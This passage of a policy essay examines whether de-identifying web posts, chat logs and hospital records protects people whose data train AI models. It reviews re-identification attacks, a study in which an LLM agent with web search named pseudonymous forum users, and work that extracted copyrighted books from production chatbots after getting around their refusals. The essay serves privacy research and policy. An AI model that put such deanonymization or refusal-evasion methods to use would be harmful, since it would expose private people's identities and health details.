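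Computing time does not fully explain why developers leave names in training data. Zambare and colleagues measured BERT at about 2,000 words a second on one chip. At that speed, a thousand chips could process Open-1B's 450-billion-token mix in about two days, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model, at 10 words a second, would be far too slow. Smaller models would still need retraining for web text. Burkin found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an openly available detector, caught only 33% and 29% of the identifiers in two sets of hospital notes without tuning, and 70% in a set of artificial clinical search queries.

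A better reason is that a general-purpose model is supposed to learn about people. If a developer applied Safe Harbor to an encyclopedia article on Angela Merkel, it would have to delete her name, her birthplace and the day she took office. It would also have to delete that she was the first woman to lead Germany, since that is a unique characteristic. Developers could mask only names that appear on very few websites, which would spare most public figures. But this would miss private people who share a name with a celebrity, and it would mask the names of obscure scientists along with those of obscure patients.

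### The ChatGPT logs

In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge had already ordered the company to preserve chats it would have deleted. The suit also led to a dispute about de-identified conversations. The news publishers asked for 120 million chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later asked to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms, arguing that at least 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

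In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it. Wang refused to reconsider the order in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026. In addition to de-identification, the judges cited the reduced size of the sample and a protective order that restricted who could see the logs and for what purpose.

Identities are harder to remove from conversations than from tables, because people identify themselves by describing their lives. The woman with epilepsy might never type her name but ask ChatGPT whether she can go back to driving the school bus. Software would probably miss some explicit identifiers too. If one conversation in ten contained a single identifier and software caught 99% of these, 20,000 conversations in the sample would still contain one.

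That risk may be tolerable in a lawsuit, where lawyers looking for copied articles have no interest in the users and a judge can punish misuse. Training has no equivalent of the protective order. The company gives the public access to the finished model, which may have memorized some of the identifying details the software missed.

### Refusals after the names are gone

All these methods conceal whom a text is about, but they don't establish whether its author agreed to the use. Health law can often accept concealment in place of consent because it mainly guards against exposure, and a patient whom nobody can identify is not exposed. Authors may object for other reasons. A novelist may not want a model to imitate her, and removing her name would only deny her credit. The forum member may not want her account of a seizure to help a company sell a product, even if nobody can identify her.

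De-identification also destroys information that a developer needs to act on a refusal. The Safe Harbor list includes web addresses, account numbers and exact dates. If a developer removed these from the forum post and from its own records, it would no longer know which site the post came from, which account posted it or when the crawler fetched it. If the woman later objected, the developer could search only for the words of the post, which its filters may have altered.

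HIPAA offers a partial solution by letting a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record so that it can find the patient again, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key to itself. TIDE 2.0 instead computes each substitute name or number from a secret key and stores no list of matches. While the hospital has the key, it could presumably recompute a patient's substitutes and find her notes in an earlier release. Posada and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody can link a release made under a new key to older ones, but once the hospital discards the old key, it can no longer find the earlier notes of a patient who withdraws.

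A holder that keeps the link between records and people can honor a refusal, but in Europe the data usually remain personal and the law continues to apply, as medConfidential argued about the coded records behind Foresight. If the holder destroys the link, it escapes most of the law, and people who object can no longer withdraw their records. An organization that would rather not deal with refusals therefore has an incentive to destroy the link.

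A legislature could remove that incentive for AI developers by making them keep two files. One would hold the training text, without private people's contact details and ID numbers. The other, with restricted access, would hold each document's web address, collection date and terms, which developers would use to apply refusals before the next training run. This second file would need protection, but for web pages it would be much less sensitive than a hospital's key, because most of the addresses are already public.

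### Scrubbing each source

Filtering identities out of public web pages is worth doing, but it protects people less than filtering hospital records does. The original page is often still online, so anyone who sees a distinctive sentence from the scrubbed copy can search for it and find the name. Developers could at least publish their filters' recall on a sample of hand-labeled pages, with separate figures for names from different languages.

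Like a hospital, the owner of a licensed archive can remove or replace some identifying details before sharing the data. A forum can replace usernames with codes and keep the key so that it can pass on later deletions. A newspaper can't do the same for the people in its articles without ruining the articles, though it could leave out addresses and the names of children.

Conversations with AI products are the texts that most need scrubbing and are among the hardest to scrub. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it told users that it would filter or obscure sensitive data. This helps people who were never asked for consent, such as a friend whose illness a user mentions. The company still needs the user's permission, and it should keep each chat linked to the user's account until training begins so that the user can still withdraw.

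A labeling company can keep paid contributors' contact details out of the training data by holding them separately and giving the developer a code for each person. With brokered data, the risk is that a broker will use de-identification to avoid asking people for permission. Many American state privacy laws exempt de-identified data, so a broker could strip the names from a list of pharmacy purchases and sell the rest for training. A law requiring brokers to produce each person's permission would have to apply before the names were removed, because afterwards nobody could check whose permission was missing.

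## Testing whether people can be found again

Laws exempt de-identified data on the assumption that nobody will re-identify the people in it. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1990s by trying to do so, with success rates ranging from 1 person in 7,500 to two in three. The rates vary mainly because the data differed. Some holders had removed little more than names, and some researchers already knew a good deal about the people they were looking for.

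### The governor's hospital record

The best-known attack to re-identify patients took place before HIPAA's privacy rules existed. The agency that insured Massachusetts state employees had given researchers hospital data on about 135,000 people. It had removed the names but left each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list gave the same three details next to each voter's name. Six people on it shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor's medical record to his office. HHS later cited this research as a reason for restricting birth dates and ZIP codes in Safe Harbor.

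Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list alone could not have proved that the matched hospital record was Weld's. The list had 54,805 names, but Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents, so another man with Weld's birthday might have lived in the same ZIP code without registering to vote. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there. If birthdays fall at random, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is (364/365)^173, or about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that someone else fitted the record equally well. News reports made the match certain, because Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 and reporters had named the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis.

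Barth-Jones also shows that Safe Harbor would have kept the voter list from identifying Weld. The data would have included only his birth year and the first three digits of his ZIP code, which about 7,300 men shared. But the correction is only partly reassuring, because it means that a newspaper story can identify a patient without any list. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a review of the method's history, adds that finding a known person's record is easier than naming the owner of a given record. It points out that an attacker probably has a target in mind and already knows something about that person, as an employer or a former husband would.

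### Matching news reports to hospital records

Sweeney then tested how often news stories are enough to identify a patient's record. Washington State sold a file of nearly every hospital stay in 2011 for $50, with ZIP codes but no names. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013), she collected 81 cases from local newspapers that named someone and said why they were in the hospital. In 35 of them (43%), exactly one record in the file matched. A reporter verified matches by contacting the patients. Some of the records also listed drug use or sexually transmitted diseases unrelated to the reason for the visit.

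Some states thought Washington's patients were unusually easy to identify because its file gave ages in months. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Maine and Vermont for *Risks to Patient Privacy*. They found a unique match for 69 of 244 people in Maine (28%) and 16 of 47 in Vermont (34%). HIPAA does not cover these statewide collections. When the team cut the data down to what HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule allows, it still matched 8 people in Maine (about 3%) and 5 in Vermont (11%).

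These are percentages of people whose accidents made the news, so they are a poor guide to patients in general, and the Vermont figure is based on five matches. They do apply to someone like the woman with epilepsy. If a local paper had named the driver of the school bus, a neighbor could have looked for her in a file like Vermont's, which anyone could download free without signing anything. It would give an age group, part of a ZIP code and the diagnoses for each emergency visit. If only one record fitted, the neighbor could learn from it that she was pregnant.

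### The Australian Medicare release

In August 2016, Australia's health department published 30 years of medical and prescription billing records for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. The department had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague report in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that they decrypted the doctors' numbers within weeks, and the government then took the file offline. They then showed that they could identify patients without decrypting anything.

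Teague first looked for herself. The file contained 17,310 women born in the same year. Adding the birth years of two of her children left 59, and adding her home state left 23. None of them matched the exact birth dates, allowing for the two-week shift, so she was not in the file. If she had been, the facts in a typical short biography would have been enough to find her record. Across the whole file, more than 55,000 women had a pattern of childbirths that no other woman their age in the file shared. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left over 9,000 of them unique, and would have ruined the data for many studies of pregnancy.

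The team then searched for politicians, athletes and other people whose surgery or children the press had reported. Its 43 searches found seven unique matches. But the file holds only a tenth of the population, so a unique match may belong to someone else with the same details. The team checked some matches against national counts of each medical procedure. One match, for a senator who had had tuberculosis, turned out to be false, because the counts listed four tuberculosis tests among men of about his age in his state at that time. Culnane and colleagues concluded that three or four of the seven were probably right.

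The OAIC, the privacy regulator that later closed the I-MED case, found that patients in the Medicare file were "not reasonably identifiable" under the Privacy Act. Culnane's team rejects that finding in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) because it had confidently identified several patients. The evidence supports the team, at least for people whose biographical details are public. The government also proposed making it a crime to re-identify people in published government data, with no general exemption for researchers. The bill, which failed, would have deterred people who reported the problem more than those who kept quiet about it.

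### Data that met the standard

None of these files met Safe Harbor as released. The Massachusetts data had full birth dates, the Washington file gave ages in months, and the Australian records had dates accurate to two weeks. Around 2010, HHS tested the standard itself by hiring statisticians to try to identify patients in 15,000 hospital records that complied with it. The records covered Hispanic patients admitted to one hospital system between 2004 and 2009. The team used an expensive commercial database of named people instead of a voter list, and the hospital system checked the team's matches against the real names. Two were correct, or 0.013% of the 15,000 records. According to Barth-Jones, the risk stayed below 0.22% even under very generous assumptions about what an attacker might know.

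The HHS test is the main support for the claim that properly de-identified data are safe. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, and 34% in attacks on health data, though the margins of error were very wide (5% to 48%, and 0% to 74%). Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met a recognized standard, and only one of those, the HHS test, was on health data.

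El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to say how well de-identification works, and that unpublished attacks could raise or lower the average. Failed attacks are less interesting to publish, and criminals have no reason to publish successful ones. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later added in a notice, *Correction*, that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all the authors consulted on de-identification. This interest is a reason to rely more on their counts, which anyone can check, than on their advice to continue with current practice.

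A later experiment suggests that the HHS team may have used too few details. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* describes how researchers attacked data from an environmental health study, using facts about participants' homes as well as their age and sex. They correctly named 8 of 32 participants from Atchison Village, a housing community in California, although the data complied with Safe Harbor. When they widened each birth year to a range of 10 or 20 years, they could name only one. Thirty-two people in one place are far too few to give a general rate, but the experiment shows that a table can comply with Safe Harbor and still contain columns that identify people.

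### Estimates from population statistics

Other researchers estimate the risk of re-identification without trying to re-identify anyone. Benitez and Malin (2010), whose results Barth-Jones reports, estimated what share of each US state's residents could be picked out in Safe Harbor data by someone with a complete and accurate list of the population. The estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.25%. With the voter lists an attacker could get, the risk was lower in many states, and zero in some whose lists lacked key information. They also estimated that the voter lists would cost between nothing and $17,000 for each person re-identified.

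In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a much higher estimate. According to the blog post *anonymous until it isnt*, by zachevans, they found that 99.98% of Americans could be correctly re-identified in any dataset from 15 demographic attributes. The two estimates are compatible because they assume the attacker has different amounts of information. Benitez and Malin's attacker knows a birth year, a sex, a rough location and perhaps a little more, while Rocher and colleagues' attacker knows 15 facts about the person and finds all 15 in the data. Neither estimate measures how often a real attacker would have that information and find it in the data. The lower estimate is more realistic for a table that a hospital has cut down to a few demographic columns, and the higher one is a better guide to a long medical history or years of someone's forum posts.

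Tools that protect data can also add risk. To combine records without exchanging names, organizations often turn each name and birth date into a scrambled code, so that records of the same patient still match. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* describes an attack on datasets that include both these codes and demographic details. The attack re-identified less than 1% of people in most populations under five million, but the rate could exceed 10% to 20% in a national population. Organizations can reduce the risk by choosing safer codes, deleting the demographic details, or letting a trusted third party do the matching.

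### Language models and hospital notes

All these studies used tables. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested free text, which is what language models learn from. For *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran them through standard de-identification software. They then trained BERT, the same small language model that Zambare's team used to find identifiers, to predict each patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighborhood income, and the year and month of the note, from the remaining text. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Its predictions of the month were only slightly better than chance.

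The imagined attacker looks up everyone who fits the guesses in a list of patients and picks one at random. The chance of naming the right patient is therefore:

chance that the patient is in the group × (1 ÷ size of the group)

If the right patient is in the group one time in ten and the group has 30 people, the chance of naming that patient is 1/10 × 1/30, or about 0.33%. An attacker who is unsure of the borough can accept two boroughs, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every such combination. The best one gave a 0.34% chance of naming the right patient, 37 times the best result (0.0091%) from always guessing the most common answer for each fact.

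The 0.34% figure depends on the attacker having a complete list of the patients, with the same six facts about each. A hospital or an insurer has such a list. A thief might too, but stolen insurance files often include diagnoses, so the thief would have less to gain from the notes. A partial list would lower the chance, and a list covering many hospitals would make each group larger. But Jiang and colleagues consider their figure conservative because a real attacker would check social media first instead of choosing from the group at random. They did not test this, so nobody knows which effect is larger. They also multiplied the success rates for the six facts, which is exact only if a wrong guess about one fact has no bearing on the others.

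Their other experiment is more troubling for the theory behind de-identification. They trained models to predict a patient's borough and scored them on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models scored 82.8 on the original notes and 78.4 on the de-identified ones, so the software had removed very little of the information that predicts the borough. Using the diagnosis alone still gave a score of 58.6, because illnesses are unevenly spread across the city. No list of identifiers to remove can fix this, since researchers need the diagnosis. But a borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more, so knowing a patient's borough is far from enough to identify them by name.

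Jiang and colleagues also multiply their rate by the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and warn that over 800,000 people could be exposed. That extrapolation is weak because exposing that many people would require an attacker with notes and a complete patient list for practically every city hospital in the country.

### Finding the authors of online posts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their own online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. The team summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly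 declined to guess in the remaining cases, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The researchers withheld their prompts and code to make misuse harder.

Lermen and colleagues chose people with public LinkedIn links because they needed to know the right answers. People who publish their identity have less reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town than people who hide it. The researchers acknowledge that their method would probably find a smaller share of ordinary pseudonymous users. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to stay about the same, which would make the names less reliable. If the agent had correctly identified only 23 of the 338 users and still made 25 wrong guesses, fewer than half of its names would have been right.

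An attacker can compensate by acting only on the surest matches. The team built a second, more controlled method to do this. A language model extracts personal details from each account's posts, a search narrows thousands of candidates to a shortlist, a stronger model reasons about which candidate fits best, and a final step calibrates how confident the attacker should be before giving a name. The team used this method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those of 987 people. At a setting where 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the accounts they were looking for. An older method that compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

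The team matched far fewer people when the accounts contained less information. It split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only opinions on films. When 99% of its matches were correct, it found 2.8% of the users. At a setting that allowed more wrong matches, it found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

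The agent also identified some people who had not linked their identities. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 who had described their past research. It named 11, and the team judged nine of these to be correct. The team checked the names by hand, so the count is less certain than the Hacker News result. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish under their own names. Even so, the agent found more than a quarter of the people it looked for, although the study's organizers had tried to protect their identities.

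### How large the risk is

El Emam and colleagues divide the risk of re-identification into the chance that someone tries to identify a person and the chance that the attempt succeeds. People who disagree about the size of the risk are often talking about different parts of it.

Those who consider the risk small mostly emphasize how rarely anyone tries to re-identify people. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that the 2011 review found only six publicized attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text, and that researchers carried out most of them to prove a point. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) calls the likelihood that an outsider would re-identify research participants "minimal". Barth-Jones compares the risk from Safe Harbor data to the risk of being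 struck by lightning.

The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, the published version of the Washington study, Sweeney reported finding no privacy violations from any state database but added that it was unclear how anyone would report one. A patient would have no way to know if her insurer had quietly matched her records. Yoo and colleagues point out that data use agreements make this worse, since a recipient who discovers a weakness by re-identifying someone has broken the agreement and has a strong reason to keep quiet. The published record therefore covers what researchers have done but very little of what companies or criminals may have done.

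Those who consider the risk serious argue that the useful content of a record itself identifies the patient. Culnane's findings on childbirth patterns and Jiang's on diagnoses support this. So do the studies that Hallaj and colleagues review, in which software recognized individuals from retinal scans with 95% to 99% accuracy and from heart recordings with 75% to 100%. The software could match two recordings from the same person but could not name that person without at least one named recording.

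The evidence that the risk is also rising comes mainly from Lermen and colleagues, who compared old and new methods on the same data and found the new ones far more effective. In 2012, Barth-Jones could reasonably argue that an attack took too much skill and time for most people to bother. An attack now costs a few dollars per person targeted, so that argument no longer holds for people who post online.

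For hospital records, the estimated risk has changed less. Jiang's 0.34% is a calculated chance for an attacker with a full patient list, so the fairer comparison is with the HHS team's worst case of up to 0.22%, which also assumed a well-informed attacker. The 0.013% in the HHS test counts only confirmed matches. Jiang and colleagues expect that agents with web access would do better, but nobody in these studies has run one on real Safe Harbor notes and checked the names. A hospital could hardly allow it, because the agent would send details of patients' lives to a search engine. Until someone tries it with volunteers' records, the best estimate of the risk for a typical patient in properly treated data is well under 1%. For a patient whose story has been in the news, it is probably several percent or more.

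### Why online text is the harder case

A hospital can protect the patients in a table by replacing every birth date with a birth year, and it then knows what it has removed from each row. Online posts have no columns, and the revealing detail might be a remark about a dog's name or a snowstorm. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, which reviewed attacks published up to late 2024, concentrated on tables because most medical data take that form. Much of what experts know about measuring the risk of reidentification, such as how to count the people who share a combination of details, therefore transfers poorly to posts.

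An attacker also needs something to match the data against. Matching hospital notes takes a list of patients, which hospitals and insurers keep private. A forum post can be matched against the rest of the web, including LinkedIn pages, staff directories and the author's other accounts, and no custodian can keep these private.

Authors who write under their own names are already identified. Re-identification is a greater threat to pseudonymous authors, and the risk grows with each post under the same username. Developers can reduce this risk somewhat by removing usernames, so that an attacker who sees only the corpus finds separate posts rather than a linked history. This would help most when the forum has closed or the author has deleted the posts, because otherwise an attacker can read them on the forum with the username attached.

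Some health data are as exposed as online posts. The Australian file linked up to 30 years of events for each patient, and patients could be found again in much the same way as people with long posting histories. The risk depends more on how much linked detail there is about one person than on whether the data are medical.

### Testing each source

HHS paid a team to try to identify people in data that had been de-identified under Safe Harbor, and had someone who knew the real names check the answers. AI developers rarely test their filters this way. A legislature could require the same test of any developer that relies on de-identification to avoid asking people for permission. An independent team would get a de-identified sample and the tools that an ordinary attacker has, and the developer would publish how many people the team named correctly and how many it got wrong. The law would also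 have to protect the testers, which Australia's bill did not do.

A re-identification test would be of limited use for public web pages. Testers could probably re-identify people who post on pseudonymous forums whatever the developer's filter removed, because the original posts are public. The test could still help a review board decide whether to leave patient forums out of the training data altogether. For pages whose authors sign their names, the developer should not claim to have de-identified anything.

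The owner of a licensed forum archive can test whether people's posts can be traced back to them, because its account records often show who wrote each post. It could ask members to volunteer for the test, since identifying people without their consent would invade their privacy. News archives pose a different risk because they are full of names. Someone who also has a state's hospital file could use news stories to identify patients in it.

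Conversations with AI products need this testing most. The company can check whether a guess about someone's identity is right, because it has its users' account details, and the interviews with scientists suggest that light redaction leaves many people findable. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested tools for removing personal details on real ChatGPT conversations and on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They gave an imagined attacker three facts about a person and measured how much more it could learn from the scrubbed text. After scrubbing with a commercial Microsoft tool, 74% of the information in the exam cases was still available. The only methods that protected people well replaced the text with artificial text generated under strict mathematical limits, and on the exam cases the result was less useful than having no patient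 descriptions. A company that wants to train on real conversations therefore cannot rely on scrubbing in place of consent.

Paid contributors resemble the scientists in the interviews. If a developer hires a specialist to write about her own work, the text may identify her even under a code number, and the developer should tell her so in the contract. Anyone testing brokered data has to assume that the recipient already holds a list with names, because brokers sell those too. Culnane and colleagues found 147,717 patients in the Australian file who each had a set of three prescriptions in 2003 that no other patient in the file shared. A company that buys a broker's nameless list of pharmacy purchases may already have bought a list of the same purchases, with names, from someone else.

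## Checking what a trained model still holds

Health rules protect patient records much more strictly than results computed from them. A hospital has to guard its patients' charts, but a journal may print a survival rate based on ten thousand of them. A trained model fits neither category well. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts until the model predicts its training text accurately. Like a survival rate, the weights combine the influence of many people, and nobody can find a name by reading them. But with the right prompt, a model sometimes reproduces a passage of its training text word for word.

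### Extraction

A model has memorized a passage if training on that passage has made the model unusually likely to produce it. Extraction means getting the model to produce the passage by prompting it. In the usual test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

A correct continuation does not prove memorization, because some text is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how often OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public, correctly continued Wikipedia passages it had trained on and passages it could not have trained on. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the comparison suggested that it would have completed 1.84% by guessing alone. About a quarter of the correct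 completions were therefore not evidence of memorization. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short continuations are thus weaker evidence of memorization, which is a problem for privacy because the details that harm people, such as a diagnosis or a phone number, are usually short.

A model can also retain far more than anyone can extract from it. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, with later books by the same authors. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reliably produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The memorized passages it was least likely to produce would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand a second is seven times the age of the universe. The model had memorized almost nothing of another book,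 *Killer Instinct*.

Commercial products add safeguards against copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four products in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the team used different settings for each product and newer models have since come out.

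Famous books are an extreme case because the web quotes them constantly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which passages were easier to extract from larger models and when they appeared more often in the training data. In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel estimated that models produce a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. The forum post about the woman's seizure would be fairly safe if it stayed on one site, but less safe once other members had quoted it.

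### Membership inference

A membership inference test estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester must already have the record, and usually checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar records from elsewhere. The result can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients of its HIV clinic, anyone who confirms that a neighbor's record was included learns the neighbor's diagnosis. For web text, membership reveals less about the person, but a writer who refused to let her work be used for training needs evidence of it to prove that a developer ignored her refusal.

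So far the test works poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that existing methods barely beat guessing on models trained on a public corpus. Hayes and colleagues did better in 2025 by training thousands of comparison models, but their success was still limited, and few outsiders could afford to do the same. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that an outsider generally cannot prove this way that a text was in the training data, because nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved without it. They allow exceptions for a long passage that the model reproduces exactly and for a random string that the writer planted beforehand.

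### Models trained on patient records

Researchers have recovered very different amounts of data from models trained on patient records, depending mainly on how the developer trained them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) recovered the most, in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They fine-tuned (further trained) an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system with the identifiers deliberately left in. When they gave the model parts of those records, its responses contained 3,192 items of PHI from the records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

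Reviewers also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the records. They found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, and 98 sensitive details that no identifier list covers, such as drug use and family relationships. De-identifying the records first would therefore have prevented much, but not all, of the leak.

The rate at which the model reproduced 30 consecutive tokens rose from 2.3% with a 50-token prompt to 28.2% with a 500-token prompt. However, the model had scored 7.2% on the longest prompts even before the fine-tuning, probably because clinical notes are full of stock phrases. An attacker using such long prompts would also need to have a good part of the patient's record already. In a medical variant of the model, the rate rose with repeated training, from 7.5% after seven passes through the records, when its diagnoses were most accurate, to 11.6% after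 ten.

Studies of models trained on coded events, like those behind Foresight, have recovered much less. Two of them used MIMIC-IV, a public research dataset of de-identified hospital records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) found that a patient's age alone never led the model to predict a sensitive diagnosis with confidence. Given the first 50 codes of a record, the model confidently predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients, and about 72% of those predictions were correct. The model could have memorized those records or learned general medical patterns. To test this, the researchers changed a patient's age and ran the model again. In two cases they examined, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model was using general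 patterns.

Patients with rare conditions should be at greater risk because the model may learn about their condition from only one record. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with diagnoses and procedures that appeared only once in the training data and found two concerning cases. But the diagnoses in those cases, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, strongly suggest substance abuse or mental illness on their own, so the test doesn't settle the risk for patients with rare conditions.

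Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) separated memorization from inference more cleanly in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on records from 228,508 patients, adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each record as a planted test item, or canary. Because the label has nothing to do with the patient's health, the model can favor the right one only by memorizing it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data. A second model, deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients, scored 1.

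The researchers also gave a model trained without the labels just enough of a record to single out one patient, and counted how often it produced a depression diagnosis. It did so in 16.4% of attempts for 300 patients with depression whose records were in the training data, and in 16.8% for 300 whose records were not. The prompts were short, so a more determined attack might have found more. An average can also hide a leak that affects only a few people. Still, the results suggest that the greater danger comes from training repeatedly on a small set of records. AI developers often do something similar when they fine-tune a general model on conversations.

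### Whether a model is personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, so the right to erasure covers a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. The European Data Protection Board rejected that as a general rule in December. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

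A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, both by direct extraction from the model and through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights, and what those means cost. A model designed to give out personal data, such as one that mimics a person's voice, cannot qualify.

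Because the likelihood must be insignificant for *any* person in the data, average results like those on MIMIC-IV cannot show that a model is anonymous. Developers still have a strong reason to claim anonymity, because the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running a model that was trained unlawfully but then made anonymous. If personal data remain in the model, the EDPB expects another company that deploys it to check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

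Since then, EU law has moved toward the view that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about coded survey comments that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. That November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. Under that approach, a model might be personal data for its developer, who has the training corpus and can check which outputs are real, but not for a company that only downloads it.

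Courts have similarly disagreed about copyright. In November 2025, London's High Court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court ruled that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were copies. OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling.

### The NIH rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a simpler answer for human genomic data. It releases these data only to approved users, who may not pass on the data or their derivatives. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on these data, including their weights, as derivatives. Approved users may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators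 who are also approved, and may not keep them when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project.

NIH did not have to show that any particular model leaked data. That makes the rule easy to apply, but it also stops researchers from sharing harmless models. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) describes the limits as a temporary pause and asks the public which privacy techniques might allow sharing to resume. NIH is less strict about summary results, such as how often a gene variant occurs in a group. A draft policy (NIH, 2025) lists them among data that typically should not need access controls.

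A rule that a model carries the restrictions of its most sensitive training document would be too strict for web text, because nobody could release a model trained on personal data. The rule suits data shared under a promise, such as hospital records covered by a business associate agreement. But the agreement's duty to return or destroy protected health information leaves it unclear whether a vendor may keep a model trained on that information.

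*Training AI on health data*, by the law firm Kennedys, recommends that customers' contracts state whether the developer may keep a trained model after termination or must delete, disable or dismantle it. *Data Access and Governance* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centers, goes further and treats a ban on training with the center's data as mandatory.

### Removing duplicates

If a vendor is going to train on the data, the easiest precaution is to delete repeated passages first. In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized text about a tenth as often. Removing duplicates also saves computing time.

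The usual deduplication software looks for exact or nearly exact copies, so it misses quotations and edited versions. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) showed that models also memorize by combining similar passages. An altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, and such copies remain widespread in real corpora after deduplication. Developers could remove looser matches too, but they would then lose legitimate text, such as several news reports of the same event.

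Deduplication does not meet the BAA's requirement to return or destroy data. It makes the model less likely to reproduce a passage later, but it does little about a passage that appeared only once in the training data and that the model memorized anyway.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

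Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

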